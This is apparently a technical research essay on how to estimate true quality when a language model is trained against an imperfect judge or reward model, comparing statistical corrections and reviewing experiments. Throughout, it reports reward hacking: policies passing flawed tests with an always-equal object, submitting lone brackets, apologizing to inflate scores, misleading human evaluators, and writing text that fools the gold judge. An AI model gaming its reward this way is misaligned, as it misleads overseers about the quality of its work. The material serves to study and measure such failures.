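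A developer who has fresh labels also has better uses for them than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues prove that, with labels from the same distribution, plain PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge better than chance. On human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, their 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on similar data and found none accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to have lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

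### Where fixed error rates are reasonable

The label shift assumption suits data in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating how common a category is from a classifier's output, makes this connection. With graded text, the causation usually runs the other way, because the graders' mark depends on the text. Fixed error rates are then an assumption about the judge and the mix of outputs, and the developer needs a reason to believe it.

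Judge error rates are most likely to stay fixed when question difficulty changes for reasons unrelated to the judge. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on one set of questions and then gives the same frozen model an easier set. Accuracy rises, but no one has selected the answers for the judge's approval. If the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers are unchanged, Rogan–Gladen gives the right accuracy, while the rectifier and the table estimated on the first set both understate the gain.

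Even here, the assumption of fixed error rates holds only roughly. Zhou and colleagues found that specificity had no consistent relation to difficulty, but that judges recognized correct answers more often on easier questions. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and they got it wrong more often on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

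A modest change in sensitivity can cancel Rogan–Gladen's advantage over the old rectifier. Suppose easier questions raise answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 and the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95, while specificity stays at 0.70. The judge then approves 0.755 of the answers. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.758, which is 0.058 too high, while the old rectifier gives 0.655, which is 0.045 too low. The old table gives 0.597.

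If the developer can see what changed, calibrating separately within groups may help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges that length, style or type of prompt may affect a judge's error rates, and suggests estimating them separately for groups such as short and long responses. Grouping by question difficulty would work the same way here, provided each group contains enough correct and wrong answers to estimate both rates. However, grouping does not protect against selection on the verdict, because that selection also changes the error rates within each group.

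## Corrections that reweight old labels by proxy score

The accuracy-given-verdict table stayed exact when training selected on the judge's verdict and nothing else. A developer whose proxy gives a range of scores can build a similar table from score bands:

1. Sort the old labelled outputs into bands by proxy score, such as ten bands of equal size.
2. Average the proxy error in each band.
3. Score a large sample from the new checkpoint and find the share of it in each band.
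4. Average the band errors, weighted by the new shares, and subtract the result from the new checkpoint's average proxy score.

Suppose the average error is 0.02 in the lowest-scoring third of base outputs, 0.10 in the middle third and 0.24 in the top third. The ordinary rectifier is then 0.12. If the new checkpoint puts 10%, 30% and 60% of its outputs in those bands, the reweighted rectifier is 0.176. If the checkpoint's average proxy score is 0.80, reweighting lowers its quality estimate from 0.68 to about 0.62.

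Reweighting old labels by proxy score allows the average error to grow as outputs move into higher score bands. But it assumes covariate shift with the proxy score as the only covariate, meaning that the relation between proxy score and human label stays the same under the new policy. It also requires that no covariate value, here a proxy score, become more common by more than some fixed factor (Ulichney and Coston, 2026, *Beyond the Training Distribution*). A developer can check this second condition from proxy scores alone, but needs labels from the new policy to check that the relation is stable.

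### Stratified PPI uses fresh labels

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar formula but doesn't need this assumption. It divides the outputs under evaluation into bands, usually ten ranges of automatic score. It then draws new labels within each band, applies PPI there, and weights the band estimates by each band's share of the outputs. PPI's guarantee still holds for any bands fixed in advance, because the labelled and unlabelled outputs in a band come from the same distribution.

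The bands' only purpose is to narrow the interval. Spreading the labels across bands in proportion to the bands' shares never gives a higher large-sample variance than PPI++. On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 labels placed mostly where the automatic scorer's uncertainty seemed highest gave about the same precision as 600 labels without the scorer.

Fisch and colleagues say that their setup does not directly apply when the human labels already exist, and leave that case to future work. So a developer who fills the bands with labels from an earlier checkpoint can't rely on their proof. The validity of the same formula then depends on the distribution of human labels at each proxy score staying the same between checkpoints.

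### Why selection on the score preserves the relation

For responses to a single prompt, the relation does stay fixed under exact tilting and best-of-n. Both methods multiply the base probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score:

$$\pi(x) = \pi_0(x)\,w(S(x)).$$

For tilting, $w(s) = e^{\lambda s}/Z(\lambda)$. For best-of-n without ties, $w(s) = nF(s)^{n-1}$, where $F(s)$ is again the fraction of base responses scoring no higher than $s$. The argument also holds with ties. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that if the developer picks at random among tied winners, $w(s)$ becomes $(F^n - F_-^n)/(F - F_-)$, where $F_-$ is the fraction scoring strictly lower than $s$.

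Now look only at responses with score $s$. Their distribution under the new policy is

$$\pi(x \mid S=s) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,w(s)}{\sum_{x':\,S(x')=s}\pi_0(x')\,w(s)} = \pi_0(x \mid S=s).$$

The factor $w(s)$ is the same for every response in the sum, so it cancels. The responses at each score therefore keep the same distribution and the same average gold score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the same result for tilting with continuous scores and show that the best-of-n factor also depends only on the score.

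In the Gaussian example, the average error at score $s$ is $s/2$ under every tilt. At $\lambda = 2$ the average proxy score is 4, so the reweighted rectifier is 2 and the quality estimate is 2, which is correct. The old rectifier gave an estimate of 4. Reweighting the old labels by proxy score therefore removes all of the bias here, even though optimization makes the average error grow, provided the developer knows the average error at every score the new policy reaches.

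Choi and colleagues tested how well a modest number of labels can estimate the relation between proxy score and human rating. They fitted curves to 30% of a set of rated items, then predicted the average human rating of the other 70% after tilting them toward high proxy scores. On news summaries, a tilt of 0.1 nats raised the average human rating by about 0.21 points. Over tilts of up to that size, the average prediction error was 0.009 for a curve constrained never to fall and 0.029 for a curve that used the average rating within each band of scores. Tilting only reweighted existing items, so the relation could not change, and the test measured only how hard it is to estimate. The tilts were also small, since choosing the higher-scoring of two responses already shifts the distribution by about 0.19 nats.

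The proof also requires the policy to have changed *through* the score. Landesberg and Narayan tested what happens when the share of good outcomes changes for other reasons, using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In their test data, the first answer won about 51% of the time. When they calibrated the judge's scores on data in which it won 30% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it won 70% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimator had almost no bias in either case.

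### Empty bands at the top

Even when the relation is stable, old labels may not cover the scores that matter. In the Gaussian example at $\lambda = 2$, only about 2 of 1,000 labelled base outputs score above 4, the new policy's median. Those two are probably only slightly above it, since base outputs above 4 average 4.42, while the new policy's outputs above 4 average 5.13.

With few labels at high scores, the developer has to use a wide top band, and optimization still raises scores within it. If each band holds a tenth of the base distribution, the top band starts at a score of 1.81. Base outputs in this band average 2.48. At $\lambda = 2$, the band holds 94% of the new outputs, and those average 4.18.

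The result then depends on what the developer averages in each band. Averaging the error and subtracting it, as described above, gives the same answer as averaging the gold scores directly if the bands are very narrow. With ten bands and unlimited labels, the two versions err in opposite directions:

| Tilt λ | True quality | Old rectifier | Ten bands, average error | Ten bands, average gold score |
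|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.20 |

The version based on errors does not remove the extra error that outputs gain within the top band, and the version based on gold scores does not count their improvement within it. Both do much better than the old rectifier at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 2$ each is off by 0.80. A large gap between the two versions indicates that the bands are too wide for the shift, and checking for it requires no new labels.

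A fitted curve avoids wide bands but has to extrapolate beyond the labelled range. Extending a straight line works for normal distributions but not for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed. Isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, becomes flat beyond the last label. When outputs score outside the labelled range, Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting no absolute quality level until new labels cover those scores. They treat more than 5% of outputs outside the range as a sign of trouble.

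A curve that can't fall also can't show quality declining at the highest scores. In the earlier three-output example, a rare output of quality 0.4 scored highest, just above a common output of quality 0.9. Isotonic regression on base outputs merges the two and assigns both a quality of 0.88, so the estimate at $\lambda = 300$ is 0.88, while true quality is 0.43. Estimating quality separately for each score would have given the right answer, although only about 6 of 300 base labels would fall on the rare output.

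### Pooling prompts

The proof covers one prompt at a time, but a developer with a few hundred labels usually builds one table for all prompts. In the pooled data, the distribution of gold scores at a given proxy score can change even if it stays the same within every prompt.

Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with a baseline $A = +1$, and half are hard, with $A = -1$. Each response has a gold score $Y = A + V$ and a proxy score $S = A + V + U$, where $V$ and $U$ are independent standard normals. For a given prompt, $S$ has mean $A$ and variance 2, and responses with proxy score $s$ have an average gold score of $(s+A)/2$. A response with a proxy score of 2 therefore has an average gold score of 1.5 if the prompt is easy and 0.5 if it is hard.

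Under the base policy, a score of 2 is 7.4 times as likely on an easy prompt as on a hard one, so the pooled average at that score is 1.38. Tilting the responses to each prompt with $\lambda = 1$ raises the average score by 2 on both kinds of prompt, to 3 on easy prompts and 1 on hard ones. These averages are equally far from 2, so a score of 2 is now equally likely on both kinds of prompt, and the pooled average at that score falls to 1.00.

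The proof fails here because the tilt is normalized separately for each prompt. The tilt multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\lambda s}$ divided by a constant that is larger for prompts with higher scores. At a score of 2, responses to hard prompts become 7.4 times as common, while those to easy prompts do not become more common. If the developer tilted one pool of outputs from all prompts, the pooled relation would stay fixed, but the easy prompts would take a larger share of the pool. Choi and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF and best-of-n work prompt by prompt.

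With unlimited labels and very narrow bands, the old pooled table gives an average quality of 1.29 at $\lambda = 1$, compared with a true value of 1 and 2 from the old rectifier. The table removes most of the bias here, but pooling can be much more damaging. In the earlier example where differences between and within prompts combined to give a slope of exactly 1, the average error in every band is zero, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of every gain in the score is error.

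The old table can also underestimate quality. Suppose $A$ is a reward model's arbitrary prompt offset, which affects the proxy score but not the gold score. Tilting the policy then raises the pooled average at a score of 2 from 0.62 to 1.00, and the old table estimates quality at 0.71 instead of 1.

Adding the prompt's baseline $A$ as a covariate fixes both cases. Given $S$ and $A$ together, the average gold score does not change, so a table or regression with both inputs gives the right answer. The developer can estimate $A$ without labels by averaging the proxy scores of many base-policy responses to each prompt. This average must then stay fixed. If the developer recalculated it from the tilted policy, it would rise by 2 for every prompt, and in the example with real quality differences the estimate would be 2, as if there had been no correction.

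Using the baseline as a covariate is more flexible than subtracting it from the score, because a regression can estimate how much of the baseline reflects real quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a regression with separate weights for the baseline and for the response's score above it. Choosing responses across prompts with this regression worked about as well as choosing them with the raw scores, changing helpfulness by −0.011 to +0.018 points. The test did not include a policy trained against the proxy, so it does not show how much the covariate would help with drift.

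### Training that generalizes across outputs

Tilting adjusts the probability of each output separately, but training a neural network cannot do that, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its outputs. A gradient step that makes one high-scoring answer more likely also changes the probability of every answer with similar features, on this prompt and on others. Two outputs with equal scores can therefore gain probability at very different rates.

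A small model shows how this can favour exploits. Suppose a policy trains on $K$ prompts, and a judge scores approved answers 1 and all others 0. Each prompt has its own honest solution, with its own logit (the adjustable number that determines its probability). There is also one exploit that the judge approves on every prompt, and it has a single logit shared by all of them. Let $p_h$ and $p_e$ be the probabilities of the honest solution and the exploit, the same for each prompt, and let $R = p_h + p_e$ be the approved share. One small step of gradient ascent on the average score changes the logits in proportion to

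$$\text{honest: } \frac{p_h(1-R)}{K}, \qquad\quad \text{exploit: } p_e(1-R).$$

Training reinforces an honest solution on one prompt and the exploit on all $K$, so the exploit gains on the honest solutions whenever $p_e$ exceeds $p_h/K$. With 100 prompts and honest solutions at 45%, an exploit that starts at 0.5% gains on them even though both kinds of answer have the same score.

An exact tilt would raise both logits equally, and this policy can represent it. Training with a KL penalty would therefore restore the original balance if run to the optimum, but might not if stopped earlier. In a small training experiment by Choi and colleagues, quality improved only about half as much as it would have under a tilt with the same KL divergence. This shows that training did not follow the tilt, but it does not show whether the gold-given-proxy relation changed.

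*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar mechanism, arguing that optimizers favour superficial features that score well because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. It adds that a checker that looks only at final answers cannot distinguish careful deduction from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with flawed tests. They found that honest solutions dominated early in training, but exploits later displaced many of them among the programs that passed. One exploit returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so it did not depend on the problem.

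The binary example from the discussion of judge error rates shows what this does to the correction. After selection on the verdict alone, the judge approved 90% of outputs, and 75% of those were correct. Suppose instead that approved exploits grow faster than approved correct answers, so that the judge still approves 90% but only 55% of the approved outputs are correct. Among rejected outputs, 12.5% are correct, as before. True accuracy is now

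$$0.90 \times 0.55 + 0.10 \times 0.125 \approx 0.51,$$

while the old table still gives 0.69. For this to happen, correct approved answers must become 4.4 times as likely relative to rejected ones, and wrong approved answers 10.8 times as likely. Under pure selection, both factors were 6.

The old table's estimate is still closer to the truth than the old rectifier's (0.80) or Rogan–Gladen's (1.00). But the proxy scores look the same whether accuracy among approved outputs is 75% or 55%, so detecting this kind of change requires fresh labels. Empty top bands can be detected from the scores alone.

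Shared parameters can also help the developer. If many prompts reward the same real skill, such as checking one's arithmetic, and each exploit works on only a few, correct answers displace the exploits. If accuracy among approved outputs rose to 90%, true accuracy would be 82% and the old table's estimate would be too low. Generalization makes the relation between proxy score and accuracy unreliable, but the direction of the error depends on whether honest work or exploitation transfers more easily between prompts.

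### A proxy retrained during the run

Developers sometimes retrain the proxy partway through a run, often because the policy has found a way to exploit it. The same proxy score may then correspond to a different average gold score. In the earlier example, sound and padded answers both scored 0.8, and base outputs with that score had an average gold score of 0.77. If the new proxy gives padded answers 0.5, only sound answers still score 0.8, and their average gold score is 0.80. Choi and colleagues recommend fresh calibration after any change to the proxy, the judge's instructions or the scoring rule, unless the change only shifts or rescales the scores by known amounts.

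Rescoring the old labelled outputs puts the table on the new proxy's scale, as it does for an ordinary rectifier. But optimizing the old proxy has already changed the policy, so its outputs at a given new score may differ in quality from the base policy's. In the Gaussian example, let the old proxy be $S_1 = Y + U_1$ and the new one $S_2 = Y + U_2$, with independent noise. The developer tilts by $S_1$ with $\lambda = 1$, switches proxies, and tilts by $S_2$ with $\lambda = 1$. True average quality is now 2 and the average of $S_2$ is 3. The base table for $S_2$ halves every score, so it gives an estimate of 1.5. This is too low because the table is based on the base policy's outputs, which lack the improvement made under the old proxy.

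Keeping the old score as a covariate solves this. The final probabilities depend only on $S_1$ and $S_2$, so the cancellation in the proof works among outputs that have the same values of both scores. The average gold score given both is $(S_1 + S_2)/3$, and both scores average 3 under the final policy, so the estimated quality is 2, which is correct. The developer therefore has to keep every proxy that shaped the policy and run each one on the old labelled outputs and the new outputs.

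Reweighting old labels by proxy score works only if training selects outputs by that score alone. When Beigi and colleagues changed the evaluator during training, their models shifted to exploits that the new evaluator still rewarded. Labels collected before the change may include few examples of those exploits.

### What covariates can and cannot repair

The same proof covers any added covariate, such as length. If the new policy differs from the old one only through the proxy score and length of its answers, the average gold score at each combination of proxy score and length stays fixed. In the example of sound and padded answers, the average gold score at a proxy score of 0.8 fell from 0.77 to 0.65 as padding spread. If length separates padded answers from sound ones, an old table that includes both proxy score and length gives the correct 0.65.

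In practice, length only partly separates thorough answers from padded ones, because long answers can be either. If training changes the mix among long answers with the same score, the table is wrong again. Adding covariates also leaves fewer labels per cell. Ten score bands and four length bands make 40 cells, so 300 labels provide fewer than eight per cell on average, and the fewest are in cells where a trained policy moves furthest from the base.

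Landesberg and Narayan measured the effect of adding response length to a calibration that maps judge scores to trusted scores. They compared five systems, including one instructed to be unhelpful. Adding length raised the share of pairs of systems ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. But for the four ordinary systems, the typical error in estimated quality rose from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding length may therefore help a developer choose the best checkpoint even if it does not make the quality estimates more accurate.

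A covariate has to be something the developer can name, and the old labels must include outputs that have it. An exploit that has not yet emerged in training meets neither condition. For example, Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy learned to submit lone brackets as answers to mathematics problems. If no labelled base answer was a lone bracket, a table based only on the verdict would group the brackets with ordinary approved answers and assign them the old accuracy. If the developer had also recorded whether each answer was a lone bracket, the cell for lone brackets would have been empty, which would at least have shown that the old labels could not estimate accuracy there.

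## What measurements on trained and compared models show

Average proxy and gold scores at two checkpoints show whether the average error grew, and therefore whether an old rectifier would have been too small. Testing whether developers can reweight old labels by proxy score instead requires gold scores for outputs with the same proxy score, from before and after training, to see whether the gold-given-proxy relation has changed. Many experiments report the averages, but few report gold scores for outputs with equal proxy scores.

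### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues shows most clearly how average error grows. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labeled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The initial policy averages zero on both the proxy and gold scales, so a rectifier measured on it would leave a bias exactly equal to the gap between the proxy and gold curves.

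Simple formulas fitted the gold scores well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The proxy scores were harder to fit, but they eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

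The $\alpha$ term behaves like the Gaussian example, in which quality and error both grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The $\beta$ term makes the error grow faster than that. Suppose that for best-of-n $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and that the average proxy score is $1.2d$. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

| $d$ | KL (nats) | $n$ | Average proxy score | Average gold score | Average error | Real share of the latest proxy gain |
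|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0% |

Very close to the initial policy, 83% of each proxy gain is a real gain in the gold score. A developer who assumed this share stayed constant would predict a gold score of 3.0 at $d = 3$, but the true value is 1.2. The gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$ and falls after that.

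Independent Gaussian noise could not cause that fall, because under such noise the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy becomes less reliable on unfamiliar outputs, caused most of it. In line with this, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger.

The experiment also shows why KL divergence is a poor guide to the size of the correction. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise its gold score, so the gap between the two was larger. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap as the smaller one.

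### Equal proxy scores under two kinds of optimization

Gold scores fell under best-of-n as well as under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selects only on the proxy score, so for each prompt, the distribution of gold scores at a given proxy score stays the same as under the initial policy. The decline must therefore already have been present in the initial policy's outputs. Among thousands of responses to a prompt, those with the very highest proxy scores had lower gold scores, on average, than some with slightly lower proxy scores. A few hundred labels on ordinary outputs would include almost none of these top-scoring responses.

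The gold score can fall even if training has not changed the relation between proxy and gold scores, because optimization can reach proxy scores above which the gold score was already declining. In that case, a developer with enough labels collected before training at those proxy scores could still reweight them correctly.

Reinforcement learning may change the relation between proxy and gold scores, because the policy's shared parameters can make one output more likely than another with the same proxy score. Comparing it with best-of-n therefore partly tests whether the relation is stable. When Gao and colleagues plotted average gold score against average proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL divergence, which supports a roughly stable relation. But the curves did not coincide. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and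 gold at first, and later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

If the relation caused these differences, a correction based on best-of-n outputs would overrate the reinforcement-learning policy early in training and underrate it near its peak.

The comparison can't settle whether the policies differ in how gold score relates to proxy score, because it uses averages over all outputs. Suppose the average gold score is 1.2 for outputs with a proxy score of 2, and 0.9 for outputs with a proxy score of 1 or 3, whichever policy produced them. A policy whose outputs all have a proxy score of 2 then has an average gold score of 1.2. A policy with half its outputs at 1 and half at 3 has the same average proxy score, but its average gold score is 0.9. To rule out a gap caused only by the spread of proxy scores, researchers would need to compare gold scores within narrow bands of proxy score,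 for the same prompts.

### Policies trained against rubrics

More recent experiments use LLM judges in place of reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A *verifier* model checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

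Before training, the weak verifier's average error on medical answers was small. Judged against the majority vote of the three-model panel, it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If we ignore the criteria's weights, the rectifier is the difference, 3.5 percentage points. For science answers, the same calculation gives 15.4 points. During training, the weak verifier's reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. The average error therefore grew, and the rectifier measured before training would have become too small.

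With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close throughout. Its initial rectifiers, 1.6 points for medicine and 3.1 for science, would have remained much more useful. The growth in error therefore depends heavily on the judge, even when the policy, questions and training settings are the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured something closer to the gold-given-proxy relation. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

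| Verifier | Subject | Wrong share of newly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are lower bounds, because a credit counts as correct if even one panel model accepts the criterion. The pattern also held for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of new medical credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

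For the weak verifier, credits gained late in training were less likely to be real than those gained early. In medicine, up to 61% of the first new credits were real, but by the end at most 35% were. A developer who applied an accuracy-given-verdict table from early in training to late credits would therefore have overstated quality.

The rise could also come from the order in which a policy learns to meet the criteria. It probably meets the easy ones first, and those it meets later may be ones on which the verifier was already unreliable. The verifier's reliability on each criterion might then not have changed. The published shares pool all criteria, so they can't distinguish this explanation from a growing tendency to exploit the verifier. Tracking the share that is wrong for a fixed set of criteria would distinguish the two.

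Most of the verifier's mistakes were ordinary. The most common, at 32.9% of the wrong credits, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Another was crediting a claim that the answer only implied. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy was mainly triggering the same kinds of mistakes more often. Old labels would at least include examples of these mistakes, unlike exploits that first appear during training.

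The training reward also didn't show when to stop. With the weak verifier, it was at or near its highest at the end of training, after the panel's reward had peaked. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that indicates roughly when the panel's reward peaks, without using an outside judge. They had the policy answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The signal could help a developer choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't measure the checkpoint's quality.

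### The choice of gold score

How much the error grows depends on what counts as the gold score. Measured against the panel's rubric grades, the strong verifier's error barely grew. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but when Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to compare medical answers without one, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

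On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points. This is partly because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and little to things it should avoid. A developer whose few trusted labels were careful rubric grades would have found almost no drift and concluded the training had worked.

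A gold judge can also overrate the same outputs as the proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The table below gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the policies trained against it.

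| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

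Agreement on fixed answers therefore did not predict how much the error would grow. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it kept getting higher scores from the gold judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the gold score of the policy trained against it fell.

The first three rows also give some evidence about the gold-given-proxy relation. Most policies trained against the immediate-score judges eventually averaged a proxy score close to the maximum of 9. Nearly all their outputs must therefore have scored near 9, so their average gold score was close to the relation's value at the top of the scale. High agreement on the fixed answers suggests that top-scoring answers there were mostly good. After training, top-scoring answers were no longer mostly good, which suggests that the relation had changed at the top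 of the scale.

This inference has two weaknesses. The fixed answers came from other models, not from the policies before training. Also, the reward was an average over the judge's possible scores, so it could take values such as 8.7 or 8.95, and small differences near the top could still have guided selection even though the plotted averages looked flat.

The policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge no longer did what users asked, although the last two rows seem to show that a better judge prevents the problem. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found that it had learned to write text that consistently led both that judge and the gold judge to rate its answers highly. The policy also scored 89.6% in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

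Fresh labels from the gold judge would not have helped in this case. A developer could have measured a new rectifier at every checkpoint, found a small average error each time, and reported excellent quality. PPI guarantees only that the estimate is right about the average gold score, and that estimate can be useless as a measure of quality if the policy can produce bad outputs that the gold judge scores highly.

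### Human approval as a proxy

Human judgment can also be the proxy that a policy learns to satisfy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving evaluators a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then comparing their verdicts with known answers. RLHF did not make the models more accurate, but evaluators approved wrong answers more often after it, by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming tasks.

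In the terms used for LLM judges, the evaluators' specificity had fallen. This directly tests the Rogan–Gladen correction's assumption that specificity stays constant, and the assumption failed. The result does not show whether the relation of gold labels to a given proxy verdict changed, because selecting on the verdict alone also lowers specificity while leaving accuracy among approved answers the same.

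Researchers who later reviewed the study's code reported bugs that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing them in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but measuring evaluators' error rates before and after training, as it did, is the right way to test whether those rates stay fixed.

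### Other measurements of growing error

The size of the growth varies greatly between settings. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes several examples:

- **Unit tests that missed faulty programs:** training against them inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.
- **A reward model that graded individual reasoning steps:** 43% of the policy's gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased its responses.
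- **A logic checker:** its reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10.

If the rephrasing did not change the quality of the reasoning, the 43% is an estimate of how much of the proxy's gain was error. These results show that average error can grow, but they do not show whether outputs with the same proxy score became worse.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy exploited this by apologizing repeatedly until training collapsed.

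The case does not say how high the apologetic responses scored, so it is unclear how well a correction based on old labels would have worked. If they scored higher than all other responses, the developer would have had a warning, because almost no old labels would have fallen in the top score band. But if apologies only raised the scores of poor responses to those of good ones, the correction would have been too optimistic, and the developer could not have detected this from the proxy scores.

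To prevent such failures, the paper proposes updating the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations. This raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set from 72.3% to 77.4% in a run with one policy and to 78.6% in a run with another. Higher accuracy on that test set doesn't establish that the average error on the policies' own outputs also shrank, as the results for the reasoning judges show.

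### Calibration carried over between models

Landesberg and Narayan tested the gold-given-proxy relation directly, but on models that had not been trained against the judge. They used one model's answers to fit a calibration curve from judge scores to gold scores, then applied the curve to other models' answers. The *residual* for each answer is its gold score minus its calibrated judge score. If the relation carries over to a new model, the residuals average zero. A negative average means the calibrated judge overrates that model.

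Their main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the gold scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve came from answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They applied it to four other policies:

| Policy | Did the calibration carry over? |
|---|---|
| Clone: the same model with a different random seed | Yes |
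| Premium: the larger Llama 3.1 405B | Yes |
| Re-prompted: the same model with different instructions | Yes |
| Unhelpful: a model instructed to confuse and mislead users | No, average residual −0.31 |

The success with the premium model shows that a calibration can still hold for a much larger model. But an average residual of zero doesn't prove that the whole relation stayed the same, because the calibration could be too high for some scores and too low for others, and the errors could cancel. The failure shows that calibrated judge scores can be far too high for a bad model, but it doesn't show that training would have the same effect.

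The second test used MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probability that a program was correct, and unit tests gave the gold score. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on programs written by GPT-4o. The calibration also worked for GPT-4o with two other sets of instructions. It failed for GPT-4o-mini, with an average residual of −0.065, and for a model instructed to write buggy code, with an average residual of −0.280.

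Adding the overestimate to each model's true pass rate gives the calibrated judge's estimate:

| Policy | True pass rate | Average residual | Implied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, used for calibration | 87.4% | 0 | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

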